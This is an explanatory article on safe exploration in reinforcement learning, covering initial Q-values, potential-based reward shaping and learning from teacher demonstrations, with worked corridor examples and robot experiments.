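# Starting reinforcement learning from prior knowledge to avoid dangerous random exploration

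## Why learning from scratch leads into danger

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. The program takes an action, receives a number as its reward, and over many repetitions shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. Researchers have applied the method to robots, model helicopters, board games, elevator control and, more recently, language models. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's 1996 survey, *Reinforcement Learning*, contrasts it with supervised learning, where a program studies examples with the right answers attached. A reinforcement learning program gets a reward for the action it took but isn't told which action would have been best in the long run, so it has to find out by trying.

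A learner that starts with no knowledge tries actions more or less at random. In a video game this only uses up computing time, but a robot arm, a chemical plant or a helicopter can break. Designers therefore often start the learner with rough estimates of what the actions are worth, recordings of a competent human operator, a neural network pretrained on stored data or, more recently, a language model.

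### A corridor beside a cliff

In a simple example, a learner moves along a corridor of ten cells, with a wall on one side and a cliff on the other. Its *state* is the cell it is in. In every cell it has four *actions*: forward, back, towards the wall and towards the cliff. Moving into the wall, or back from the first cell, leaves it where it is. Moving forward from the tenth cell reaches the goal, earns a *reward* of 1 and ends the *episode* (one complete attempt). Moving towards the cliff earns −100 and also ends the episode. All other moves earn nothing.

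The bottom of the cliff is an *error state*. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2012) defines this as an undesirable state that ends the learner's control and damages the learner or something else.

A *policy* is the rule by which the learner picks an action in each state. Its quality depends on the *return*, the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted by a factor γ per step:

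return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, the reward at the goal is worth its full value from the tenth cell and about 0.39 of that from the first, so a direct route has a higher return than a slow one. The *Q-value* of an action in a state, written Q(s, a), is the estimated return from taking that action and acting well afterwards. The corridor's Q-values form a table of forty numbers. In the correct table, the ten cliff entries are −100 and the other thirty are between 0 and 1.

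The learner does not have the correct table. It begins with *initial values*, commonly all zero, and corrects one entry after every step. The best-known rule for doing so is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state just reached, and the maximum runs over the actions available there. The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and the new estimate from the latest step. The step size α is the fraction of that gap to close. With α = 0.5, the first fall from a given cell moves its cliff entry from 0 to −50, and a second fall moves it to −75. The effect of reaching the goal spreads slowly to earlier cells. The first arrival changes only the entry for "forward" in the tenth cell, the second changes the ninth cell's, and the first cell's entry does not change until the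 tenth successful pass.

Q-learning's estimates are proven to converge to the correct values if, among other conditions, the learner keeps trying every action in every state indefinitely, including stepping off the cliff in the corridor.

### The risk in numbers

When all forty entries are zero, all four actions have the same value, so the learner picks among them with equal probability and has a 25% chance of falling at each step. If it learned nothing from its falls, it would cross the whole corridor about once in 11,000 attempts. Kaelbling and colleagues write that agents with no initial knowledge either wander without getting near the goal or get "killed" immediately. They also reviewed several working applications of the time, mostly robots, and found that every one had needed extra knowledge programmed in by hand. The robots included four disk collectors whose batteries lasted less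 than twenty minutes, which left them little time to wander.

A learner can use what it has learned from its falls by choosing the *greedy action*, the one with the highest current Q-value. If it always does so, it can get stuck on a worse action, because an unlucky early result may make the best action look poor, and the learner never corrects its estimate of an action it never repeats. The usual remedy is *ε-greedy exploration*, in which the learner takes a uniformly random action with probability ε and the greedy action otherwise.

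Suppose this learner starts with the correct table and ε is set to 0.1. The greedy action is always safe, but one step in ten is random, and one random action in four leads off the edge. Each step therefore carries a 0.1 × 0.25 = 2.5% chance of a fall, and over a ten-step pass the chance is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. The correct table doesn't remove this risk because random steps ignore it. Kaelbling and colleagues object more generally that when such a learner experiments, it is as likely to try a clearly hopeless alternative as a promising one.

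*Boltzmann exploration* makes the experiments depend on the values by choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where the "temperature" τ sets how strongly the values count. If the cliff action has a value of −100, the other three are rounded to 0, and τ is 10, then the cliff action gets a weight of e⁻¹⁰, about 0.000045, against 1 for each of the others. The learner therefore chooses it with a probability of about 0.0015% per step.

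| Action rule | All initial values 0 | Cliff action at −100, others at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.1 (ties broken at random) | 25% per step, 94% over ten steps | 2.5% per step, 22% over ten steps |
| Boltzmann, τ = 10 | 25% per step, 94% over ten steps | 0.0015% per step, 0.015% over ten steps |

Initial values therefore protect the learner only on steps where the action rule uses them. The left-hand column also shows that the Boltzmann rule is as dangerous as any other when the table is empty. The temperature matters too, since even the correct table leaves an 11% chance of a fall at each step when τ = 100. Designers often begin with a high ε or τ and lower it as learning proceeds, which concentrates the randomness in the early steps, when good initial values could help most.

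### Danger that the learner has to meet first

García and Fernández (2015) argue in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* that even a careful learner could not fill in the cliff entries by itself without falling. Without outside knowledge, it can learn only from its own interactions. Before its first fall, the entry for the cliff looks like any other, so the learner must visit the error state before it can label that state as one to avoid. Some error states are traps, from which the learner can no longer reach the best policy, and some damage the learner or its surroundings. The learner should therefore avoid such states from the start, which requires knowledge from another source.

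Raising the penalty for a fall from a hundred to a million does not help, because the value in the table would still be zero until the first fall.

A better reply is that the learner can generalise. With a separate entry for each cell, it has to fall at least once from each of the ten cells to learn about them all. If it treats neighbouring cells as similar, it might fall once and avoid the edge everywhere. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, consider the ability to draw conclusions about unvisited states and actions critical for safety, and their method provides it through beliefs that link the unknown parts of an environment. Generalisation reduces the number of falls, but most of the argument still holds, because the belief that cliffs continue from one cell to the next is prior knowledge, and without some further hint the learner still needs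 the first fall.

A fall in the corridor above is acceptable because a new episode begins afterwards. Moldovan and Abbeel point out that most guarantees for exploration methods make a similar assumption, called *ergodicity*, that any state can be reached from any other under some policy, so the learner can eventually recover from every mistake. They judge that most physical systems would break before the learner had explored a reasonable amount. A helicopter that crashes while learning to fly, for example, cannot recover on its own.

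Without this assumption, the guarantees no longer hold. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) reduce the difficulty to a choice between two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner cannot tell beforehand which is which. Trying either action risks permanent low reward, but avoiding it risks missing permanent high reward. No algorithm can guarantee a good result here without assuming that errors are recoverable, that the learner knows something in advance, or that it can ask for help.

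*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a far more general result. It considers a learner whose performance is guaranteed to approach the best possible from its current position, in any environment with computable probabilities. Such a learner must keep trying everything, because any course of action it neglects might turn out to be the best. If the true environment never offers close to the maximum reward forever, then any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become permanently inaccessible. When that event is the learner's own destruction, the learner ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning so confined that it can no longer even destroy itself.

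The theorem describes what happens as time goes to infinity, so a robot with a working life of five years may never perform the fatal experiment. It also applies only to learners that exclude no computable environment in advance. That condition points to two ways to avoid the danger. The learner can rule out some environments from the start, which gives up the universal guarantee, or it can leave the exploring to someone competent. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, likewise hold that in fully general environments an agent cannot guarantee safety on its own and needs some external guidance.

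Learning from scratch works well enough in some settings. Kaelbling and colleagues report that a basic version of TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, played respectably after learning by playing against itself with very little built-in knowledge of the game. Backgammon suits this approach because every game ends, the dice lead to varied positions whatever the policy, and a lost game damages nothing. Designers of physical machines can try to make the body tough enough to survive random exploration. *The Open Ant* (2026) presents a research robot built for this purpose, with large motors for its size and joints that cannot drive one part of the body into another. It adds that more complex robots could require substantially more effort. Toughness also protects only the robot, not whatever it runs into.

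### Three uses of outside knowledge

In their 2015 survey, García and Fernández distinguish three ways of bringing outside knowledge into exploration. All three can draw on a *teacher*. The teacher may be a person, a hand-written controller or an earlier policy, and need not be an expert.

With *initialisation*, the designer sets the values the learner starts with. In the corridor, the designer could set the cliff entries to −100 before the first step. The learner then explores on its own. The survey describes systems that switch at this point to Boltzmann or fully greedy choice based on the initial values, which is consistent with the arithmetic above.

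*Deriving a policy from demonstrations* lets a program learn a policy before it faces the danger. Someone walks the corridor several times while the program records each state and action. The program uses the recordings to build a model of how the corridor responds, works out a good policy inside the model, and only then tries it in the real corridor. Researchers have used this method to fly helicopters.

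*Advice during exploration* keeps the teacher present while the learner acts, ready to supply a safe action when either of them judges it necessary.

The survey uses "bootstrap" to mean giving the learner initial knowledge, but reinforcement learning textbooks also use the word for updating one estimate from another. In Q-learning, for example, the new estimate for one state relies on max Q(s′, a′), which is itself only an estimate for the next state. This requires no prior knowledge, so a learner with an empty table does it from the first step. From here on, *bootstrapping* means giving the learner a start from prior knowledge, and *temporal-difference update* means updating one estimate from another.

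Bootstrapping in this sense can make learning faster, because the learner begins near the relevant states and actions and doesn't have to find them through random exploration. It can also make learning safer, because the learner can avoid some errors without having made them first. But faster learning isn't always safe, and a learner that improves much more quickly may still fall off the cliff on one pass in five.

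Starting from prior knowledge may bias the learner. García and Fernández caution that an initialisation with gaps may lead to a suboptimal policy, and wrong entries can also do harm. Ebtekar and Cohen cite a proof by Leike and Hutter that a learner which acts on its prior beliefs may never become optimal if it believes exploring would lose too much reward. Suppose the corridor had a plank bridge at the sixth cell that gave a short cut across the gap to the goal, but the designer had marked that step −100 along with all the others. The Boltzmann rule that keeps the learner from falling would also keep it off the bridge, and at τ = 10 it would try the plank only about once in 66,000 visits to that cell.

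## How initial values decide which actions are tried

The corridor learner began with zero in every entry of its table. If it begins with 10 or −10 in every entry instead, it behaves differently from the second step on, even though the corridor and its rewards stay the same.

### The first update

Suppose every entry starts at the same number, Q₀. The learner takes an action, receives a reward r and arrives in a state that it has not updated yet and that does not end the episode. The highest value there is also Q₀, so the Q-learning rule becomes:

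Q(s, a) ← Q₀ + α [ r + γQ₀ − Q₀ ] = Q₀ + α [ r − (1 − γ)Q₀ ]

The entry for the action rises if r is above (1 − γ)Q₀ and falls if r is below it. A reward of c on every step forever has a return of c/(1 − γ), so with γ = 0.9, a starting value of 10 is correct for a learner that earns 1 on every step, and −10 is correct for one that loses 1 on every step. Ordinary moves in the corridor earn 0, so their entries fall if they start at 10 and rise if they start at −10.

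With Q₀ = 10, a move with no reward has a target of 0.9 × 10 = 9, so its entry drops towards that value. The other three entries in the cell are still 10, and a greedy learner picks one of those next time. No target in the corridor exceeds 9, so an action the learner has tried always ranks below one it hasn't. By its fourth choice in any cell, the learner has tried all four actions there, including the step off the cliff.

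With Q₀ = −10, the same move has a target of −9. Its entry rises towards −9 and becomes the highest in the cell, so the learner repeats the move. If the first move was into the wall, a purely greedy learner pushes against the wall forever, because the entry for that move rises slowly towards 0 while the untried ones stay at −10.

Initial values above the true ones are *optimistic*, and those below are *pessimistic*. In *Reward function and initial values*, Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2006) derive the same threshold and call the two behaviours "systematic exploration" and "moving round in circles". They tested initial values on a simulated mouse in a 20-by-20 maze, with a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese. With initial values above zero, the mouse searched the whole maze and found the cheese sooner in the first trials, but it kept exploring and took longer routes in later ones. They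 show no results for values below zero because the mouse took too long to reach the cheese.

In both the maze and the corridor, the threshold is zero, which is lower than the true values of good actions. In the corridor, for example, the correct value of "forward" in the first cell is about 0.39. A starting value of 0.1 is too low there, but it still pushes the learner towards untried actions, because the values of actions that earn nothing fall below 0.1 once they are tried. Until the learner finds the goal, its behaviour depends on how the starting values compare with the rewards it has received so far.

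### Time to the first success

If all values start at zero and only the goal gives a reward, the greedy rule has no basis for preferring one action over another. Every update leaves the values at zero until the learner first reaches the goal, so it wanders at random until then. In a corridor of twenty cells where one action leads forward and the other leads back to the start, a random walker needs about 2.1 million steps on average to get through.

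Earlier work had concluded that learners without prior knowledge could need a number of steps exponential in the size of the task unless designers extended the learning method. Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, prove that designers can make the time to reach a goal polynomial with a much smaller change, either penalizing the learner for each action or changing the initial values.

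*Exploration with and without a Map* (Koenig and Simmons, 1993) describes one such learner. Each action costs 1, all values start at zero, and the learner always takes the greedy action. Without discounting, the true values are minus the number of steps to the goal, so zero is optimistic. The learner reaches a goal within a number of steps that grows at most with the cube of the number of states, n. No algorithm that starts without knowing what its actions do can improve on this cubic growth in the worst case, because in some state spaces any such algorithm may need (n³ − n)/6 steps, or 166,650 for a hundred states. Keeping a map of where each action led still helps in some state spaces. In one with 101 states, plain Q-learning can need at least 62,475 steps, while a version with a map needs at most 3,974.

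The cubic bound requires a finite number of states, actions that always have the same effect, and a learner that can see which state it is in. It also requires ergodicity, which fails if a fall destroys the robot. If a fall only returns the robot to the start, the condition holds, but a fall is counted in the bound as one step, like any other.

Giving each action a negative reward also makes ending the episode early more attractive. If each corridor step has a reward of −1 and γ = 0.9, crossing from the first cell has a return of about −6.1, so falling would be the better choice if its penalty were only 5. Koenig and Liu (2002), in *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, study this kind of problem for robots near staircases and steep slopes, where reaching the goal at all usually matters more than speed.

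### Rewards that act like initial values

Designers often try to speed up learning by adding rewards for progress, called *reward shaping*, but these rewards can mislead the learner. In a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal instead rode in a loop, repeatedly collecting the progress reward.

Ng, Harada and Russell proposed a safer form in 1999. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which is higher for more promising states. A step from s to s′ then earns an additional

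F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

When these terms are discounted and summed over a sequence of steps, the γΦ(s′) from one step cancels the −Φ(s′) from the next, and in the long run only −Φ of the first state remains. Every policy's return from a given starting state therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) states this classical guarantee for potentials that stay fixed over time.

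*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that a designer can get the same effect as shaping without changing the rewards. The proof compares two Q-learners with the same step size. Learner A starts from Q₀(s, a) and receives the shaping rewards as well as the ordinary ones. Learner B starts from Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives only the ordinary rewards. If both go through the same experiences, B's table always equals A's table plus Φ(s).

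This is true at the start. Suppose it is still true just before a step from s to s′. Learner A's correction, before multiplication by α, is:

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q_A(s′, a′) − Q_A(s, a)

Learner B's correction is:

r + γ max [Q_A(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q_A(s, a) + Φ(s)]

Since Φ(s′) is the same for every action in s′, it can be taken out of the maximum as γΦ(s′), which makes the two expressions identical. Both learners therefore change the same entry by the same amount, so their tables still differ by exactly Φ(s). The same argument applies to every later step.

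The learners also choose actions in the same way if their policy is *advantage-based*, meaning that its probabilities depend only on the differences between the Q-values in a state. Greedy and ε-greedy policies qualify because adding the same number to every Q-value in a state leaves the ranking unchanged. Boltzmann exploration qualifies because the factor exp(Φ(s)/τ) appears in every weight and cancels. Choosing actions in proportion to their Q-values does not qualify. Q-values of 1 and 3 would give probabilities of 25% and 75%, but adding 10 to both would change the probabilities to about 46% and 54%.

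Wiewiora therefore advises putting the potential into the initial values and leaving the rewards alone in tasks with separate, countable states. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for the equivalence between the two methods unrealistically strict. However, the requirement of identical experiences is less strict than it sounds, because two learners with the same advantage-based policy choose their first action with the same probabilities. The probabilities of what happens next and of the second action are then also the same, so on average the learners behave the same.

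Other conditions matter more in practice, such as keeping the potential fixed. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a potential that changes during training still preserves the best policy but no longer corresponds to any simple choice of initial values. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, use the learner's current value estimates as a changing potential and report faster training on Atari games. Neural networks add a further complication because an update for one state also changes the values of others. Lobel, Gottesman and colleagues, in *Optimistic Initialization for Exploration in Continuous Control*, warn that the optimism from simple initial values can quickly disappear in these networks.

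### Adding a constant to every reward

Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, study the simplest kind of shaping, which adds the same constant b to every reward. In a task that never ends, this raises all true values by b/(1 − γ), so a table that starts at zero is lower relative to them by that amount. The learner behaves as if the rewards were unchanged and the table had started at −b/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, subtracting 1 from each reward has the same effect as starting the table at 10, and adding 1 has the same effect as starting it at −10.

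A positive bonus meant to encourage exploration can therefore discourage it. Random network distillation gives a bonus for unfamiliar states. The bonus is never negative and begins high everywhere, so it has the same effect as starting with pessimistic values. Sun and colleagues added it to DQN, a version of Q-learning with a neural network, on a car-driving task and four grid mazes, and it did worse than DQN alone. When they subtracted a constant so that the bonus was never positive, it did better. They argue that a greedy learner has to visit a new state before it can receive the bonus, whereas an optimistic value makes the untried action attractive beforehand.

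In simulated walking and running tasks, a learner trained three value networks with shifts of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 and picked one at random for each policy update. This beat the standard method, TD3, in all five tasks. Positive shifts helped when a learner had only recorded data to learn from, a setting where pessimism is useful.

Adding a constant to every reward is no longer comparable to changing the initial values when episodes can end, as Müller and Kudenko observe. In the corridor, adding 1 to every reward gives a learner that pushes against the wall forever a return of 10, while crossing to the goal brings only about 6.9, so the best policy is never to reach the goal. Subtracting 20 from every reward gives crossing a return of about −130 and an immediate fall −120, so the best policy is to jump. Starting the table at −10 or at 200 would not have changed the best policy in either case.

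### Fitting the shaping to the starting values

Shaping and initial values add together, so a good potential can fail if the table's initial values are badly chosen. Müller and Kudenko show this with a 25-by-25 grid in which a learner must get from one corner to the opposite corner, with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. They used the true value of each state as the potential, which should be the best possible guidance. The shaped reward is then zero for a step along a shortest route and negative for any other step.

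Under the first-update rule, the ideal initial value is slightly below zero. A good step then raises its entry, so the learner repeats it, while a wasted step lowers its entry. If γ is 0.95, as in the later grid experiments, the initial value must lie between about −0.09 and 0 for this to work everywhere, because wasted steps far from the goal incur only a small penalty.

| Initial value | Entry after a good step | Entry after a wasted step | Result |
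|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | falls | falls | no convergence in 100,000 steps |
| 0 | stays the same | falls | fast at first, slow to become stable |
| −0.01 (printed as 0.01) | rises | falls | fast and stable |
| −1 | rises | usually rises | no convergence in 100,000 steps |

The paper gives the third value as 0.01, but this must be a misprint, because it describes that starting value as pessimistic about the best actions and recommends a value below zero. If an entry started at +0.01, even a good step would lower it, and the learner would go on to try every other action in the state.

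Designers can't always choose the starting values, especially in a neural network. Müller and Kudenko therefore shift the potential instead:

Φ_b(s) = Φ(s) + b/(γ − 1), with b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r

Here r is the ordinary reward per step. The shift adds b to the reward for each step that doesn't end the episode. This choice of b cancels the effect of both Q₀ and r in the first-update rule. In a second set of grid experiments, with initial values of −1, 0 and 1 and a reward only at the goal, the learner found the best policy within 250,000 steps only when b had the value from the formula.

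The shift fails at *terminal states*, which end an episode. Their potential has to be zero because there is no later step in which to subtract it. With γ = 0.95, an initial value of 0 and a reward of −1 per step, b is 1 and the potential of every other state drops by 20. Any step that ends the episode then earns an extra 20, whether or not it reaches the goal. In the grid, this included running out of time after 250 steps. Some training runs converged very quickly, but others kept returning to the cell where an earlier episode had timed out. In theory, such a learner would eventually recover, since the best policy has not changed, but it didn't do so within the time allowed.

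The same effect can make failure attractive. In Cart Pole, a standard task, the learner balances a pole on a moving cart and earns 1 per step until the pole tips too far or the cart leaves its track. The formula gives b ≈ −1. With γ = 0.99, this adds a helpful penalty of about 100 for ending the episode, whereas b = 1 would add a bonus of about 100 for dropping the pole. The full paper accordingly reports good results when b is zero or negative and scores near zero when b is positive. The shorter conference version by Müller and Kudenko reverses these signs, which is inconsistent with their formula.

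Even a well-placed potential can produce a negative shaping reward for real progress. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a step from a potential of 0.90 to one of 0.95 gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0.95 − 0.90 = −0.045. Müller and Kudenko reduce this problem with potentials that grow exponentially towards the goal, so that each improvement outweighs the discount.

### Preventing the first bad step

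A potential that depends only on the state cannot stop the learner from stepping off the cliff the first time. In any corridor cell, it adds the same Φ(s) to the values of all four actions (forward, back, into the wall and off the cliff), and an advantage-based policy depends only on the differences between those values. The learner receives the shaping reward for a fall only after falling. The designer can't give the bottom of the cliff a low potential either, because it is a terminal state and its potential must be zero.

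State potentials can still keep a learner away from dangerous areas. Suppose the corridor had two lanes, and the designer gave the outer lane, beside the cliff, a potential of −5 and the inner lane 0. The first step into the outer lane would lower the entry for that step, and the learner would then prefer other actions. But it would have to enter the outer lane once from each cell to learn this, and once there, all four actions would again look equal. A learner that can predict where its actions lead, such as a backgammon program, avoids this difficulty because it can compare the resulting states before it moves.

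For learners without such a model, the prior knowledge has to distinguish between actions. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan developed a method for this in 2003, which they called potential-based advice. The potential is now Φ(s, a), with a separate number for each action. In the "look-ahead" version of the method, the shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the action that the learner currently ranks highest in the next state. The Q-values that result are too low by Φ(s, a). This error differs between actions, so the learner has to correct for it by choosing the action with the highest Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a). The proof for state potentials carries over with this change, and the method is equivalent to starting the table at Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s, a).

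With Φ = −100 for the cliff action and 0 for the others, a greedy learner avoids the edge from its first step because it adds Φ to its Q-values when choosing an action, before it has received any reward. In the "look-back" version, the shaping reward compares the latest action with the previous one, and the learner chooses by its Q-values alone. This can speed up learning, but it doesn't steer the learner away from the edge before its first fall.

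### Finding the goal without testing the cliff

In the original corridor, a purely greedy learner that starts with 10 in every entry always finds the goal. It also falls exactly ten times, once from each cell, because an untried cliff entry has the same value as any other untried entry. One fall lowers that entry enough that the learner never repeats the step.

When every entry starts at −10, the learner falls about 0.4 times on average, but it reaches the goal in just one case out of 59,049. In each cell, it settles on the first action that does not end in a fall. Only one of the three safe actions leads forward, so the learner must find that one before the other two, ten times in a row. Otherwise it stays against the wall or keeps going back and forth between two cells. Adding ε-greedy exploration would eventually get it out of these loops, but a random step is as likely to go over the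 edge as forward.

If the whole table starts at one optimistic value, the learner tries every action, including the hazardous ones, and finds the goal. A single pessimistic value keeps it away from the hazards, but only because it tries almost nothing. The designer can avoid both problems by giving different actions different initial values. If the designer sets the ten cliff entries to −100 and the other thirty to 10, the greedy learner explores every safe action, finds the goal and never falls. But if the designer overlooks one cliff entry and leaves it at 10, the learner will step off the cliff there.

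## Filling in the values from a teacher's demonstrations

A designer can set forty initial values by hand, but a robot that measures its position and heading on a continuous scale has far more states than anyone could list. Instead, a teacher who can already do the task performs it a few times, and a program works out the values of the actions from the recording.

### From a recorded run to value estimates

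For each step of a demonstration, the program records the state, the action, the reward and the next state. The Q-learning rule uses only these four items, whoever chose the action, so the program can apply it to the recorded steps as if the learner had taken them itself.

Suppose a teacher starts in the eighth cell of the corridor and moves forward three times to reach the goal, earning 0 for each of the first two steps and 1 for the third. The table starts at zero, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5. If the program replays the steps in order, the reward moves back only one cell per replay, as in ordinary Q-learning. If it replays them in reverse, the tenth cell's entry rises to 0.5, the ninth cell's target is then 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the reward reaches all three cells in a single replay.

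| Value of "forward" | Cell 8 | Cell 9 | Cell 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One replay, first step first | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| One replay, last step first | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.5 |
| Three replays, first step first | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Three replays, last step first | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Correct value | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

*Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (Lin, 1992) used this backward replay with recorded "lessons". The learner moved around a simulated 25-by-25 grid, collecting food and avoiding four enemies, with a reward of 0.4 for each piece of food and −1 for dying. Lin recorded two lessons by playing the game himself, and got all the food in both. The program replayed them between the learner's own games, less often as training went on. In an easy version of the task, the lessons made almost no difference. In a harder version, where the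 learner could not apply what it had learned about one direction to the other three, the lessons noticeably sped up learning, but final performance was about the same.

Lessons mattered more for a robot that had to dock with a battery charger by driving into it hard enough to make a tight connection. Without a teacher, the robot quickly learned to avoid obstacles, so it never touched the charger or found the reward. After one lesson it could learn the task, and after four it learned rapidly.

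### Why the teacher can be mediocre

Q-learning is *off-policy*, which means it can learn about the best policy from actions that another policy chose. This works because its update rule uses the maximum value in the next state. Suppose the teacher in the example bumps into the wall once in the ninth cell before moving on. After enough replays, the ninth cell has a value of 0.9 for "forward" and 0.81 for "towards the wall". The eighth cell's target uses the higher value, so its entry settles at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, just as if the teacher had never hit the wall. A rule that used the teacher's actual next action would give about 0.73.

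Taking the maximum also lets the learner combine parts of different runs. If one teacher wastes time in the first half of the corridor and another in the second half, the learner can follow the better one in each half.

A program that copies the teacher instead learns which action the teacher took in each state, and ignores the rewards. In the ninth cell it has one example of moving forward and one of hitting the wall, with no reason to prefer either. Lin lists three drawbacks of copying: the teacher has to cover most of the situations that the learner will meet, has to be available when a new one comes up, and has to be an expert. Even an expert may be a poor model for a robot, because a person may act on information that the robot's sensors cannot detect.

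The quality of the teacher affects the final result unless the learner keeps a separate entry for each state and action and continues to try them all. Larger tasks need a function that generalises, so a bad example can also lower the estimates for similar states. Lin therefore left out recorded actions that the learner's current policy would almost never choose, except those in his own lessons, because they were nearly optimal.

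Driessens and Džeroski (2004), in *Integrating Guidance into Relational Reinforcement Learning*, measured how the teacher's quality affected learning in the computer game Tetris. A simple hand-written teacher cleared an average of 6.3 lines per game, and a learner shown its games at intervals during training went on to clear more than 12. A teacher that cleared 16.7 lines produced a better learner, but the difference between the two learners was smaller than the difference between their teachers. Other methods of the time played about ten times better than these learners, so the experiment is useful mainly for comparing the teachers.

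### States and actions the teacher never showed

A few demonstrations cover only a small part of what a robot may meet, so the learner has to estimate the remaining values. Q-learning is sensitive to errors in those estimates because it updates each value using the highest estimate among the next state's actions. A single estimate that is far too high for an untried action can therefore raise the values of earlier states and lead a greedy learner to try that action.

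*Practical Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Spaces* (Smart and Kaelbling, 2000) introduced an algorithm for this problem, later called HEDGER. The algorithm stores the experiences and estimates a new Q-value by *locally weighted regression*, which fits a line or surface to the stored points and gives nearby ones more weight. Such a fit can be accurate among the stored points but badly wrong just outside them. *Making Reinforcement Learning Work on Real Robots* (Smart, 2002) illustrates this with a curve fitted to points between 0 and 5. Beyond 5, the prediction soon moves away from the true curve.

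HEDGER checks each query before answering it. It joins the state and the action into one list of numbers, x, and finds the k stored points closest to it. With those points as the rows of a matrix X, it calculates

xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

which measures how far x lies from the centre of the stored points, allowing for how widely they spread in each direction. If the result is larger than the same measure for every one of the k points, x lies outside the data and HEDGER does not use the regression. In one dimension, suppose the stored points lie at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 from their centre. The measure is then x²/10, and its largest value among the stored points is 0.4. A query at 1.5 scores 0.225 and passes, while a query at 3 scores 0.9 and fails.

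HEDGER also rejects a prediction that is too high or too low to be plausible given the rewards so far. It then returns a fixed default value in Smart's thesis, and a weighted average of nearby stored values in the version used for the robot experiments below. That average can never be higher than the highest of those values. The test for whether the stored data cover a point can still miss gaps inside the data. If the stored points form a C, for example, the empty middle counts as covered.

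Another approach fills every gap by assuming that neighbouring states have similar values. The program links each state to its neighbours, keeps the values from the demonstrations fixed, and chooses the others to minimise the sum of squared differences between neighbours. If a state lies between two others that are two and four steps from the goal, it gets a distance of three. In a small maze, a single demonstration gave the learner a head start of 95 to 300 episodes of ordinary learning, depending on the demonstrator's skill. However, using each cell's grid distance to the goal, without any demonstration, gave a better start than the weaker demonstrators did.

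### Two phases on a real robot

*Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Robots* (Smart and Kaelbling, 2002) divides learning into two phases. In the first, a simple control program or a person with a joystick drives the robot. The learner has no control, but it observes every state, action and reward and updates its values. The teacher's job is to take the robot to rewards. When the values seem good enough, the second phase begins and the learner drives, continuing to update its values as in ordinary Q-learning. If the teacher was a program, it can keep running in the background and give advice.

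Smart and Kaelbling contrast this with Lin's lessons, which they describe as hand-built sequences. Someone who writes such a sequence has to know how the robot moves and what its sensors will read, and any mistake goes into the lesson. A recording of the real robot avoids both problems.

They tested the scheme on a wheeled robot with a laser range-finder. The learner controlled only how fast the robot turned, and a fixed rule determined its forward speed. After every five training runs, they switched learning off and measured how many steps the robot needed from ten starting positions.

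In the first task, the robot had to drive to the end of a corridor, with a reward of 10 there and 0 everywhere else. The teacher was a one-line program that turned the robot in proportion to its angle from a target point ahead. Smart and Kaelbling changed the strength of the turn from run to run to give the learner more varied experience. After 30 of these runs, the learned policy was significantly faster than the best of them. After another 35 runs under its own control, it was statistically indistinguishable from the best that one of the researchers could do with the joystick.

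In a second, longer corridor, a person drove during the first phase, and drove sloppily. The learner needed fewer demonstrations and improved faster during them, which Smart and Kaelbling attribute to the greater variety of human driving. It again ended up performing as well as the best joystick run.

The second task was to reach a target about three metres away without hitting an obstacle, with a reward of 1 for reaching the target and −1 for a collision. This was harder because there were no walls to keep the robot on course, and a nearly perfect policy could drive just past the target. The learner did not reach the target from any test position until it had been given fifteen demonstrations, but soon afterwards it could reach it from all of them.

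Training took about two hours for each task. To estimate how long a learner would need without a teacher, Smart and Kaelbling simulated a robot that turned at random.

| Task | With demonstrations, real robot | Random turning, simulated robot |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor | about 2 hours to reach final performance | just over 2 hours, at best, to find the first reward |
| Target at 3 metres | about 2 hours to reach final performance | 18.7% of runs found the target within a week, after 6.5 hours on average |

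Smart and Kaelbling concede that a better way of choosing actions could shorten the corridor times. The result for the target is stronger evidence, because the simulated robot started pointing straight at the target with no obstacle in the way. Even the successful runs took longer on average than the real robot's battery would last.

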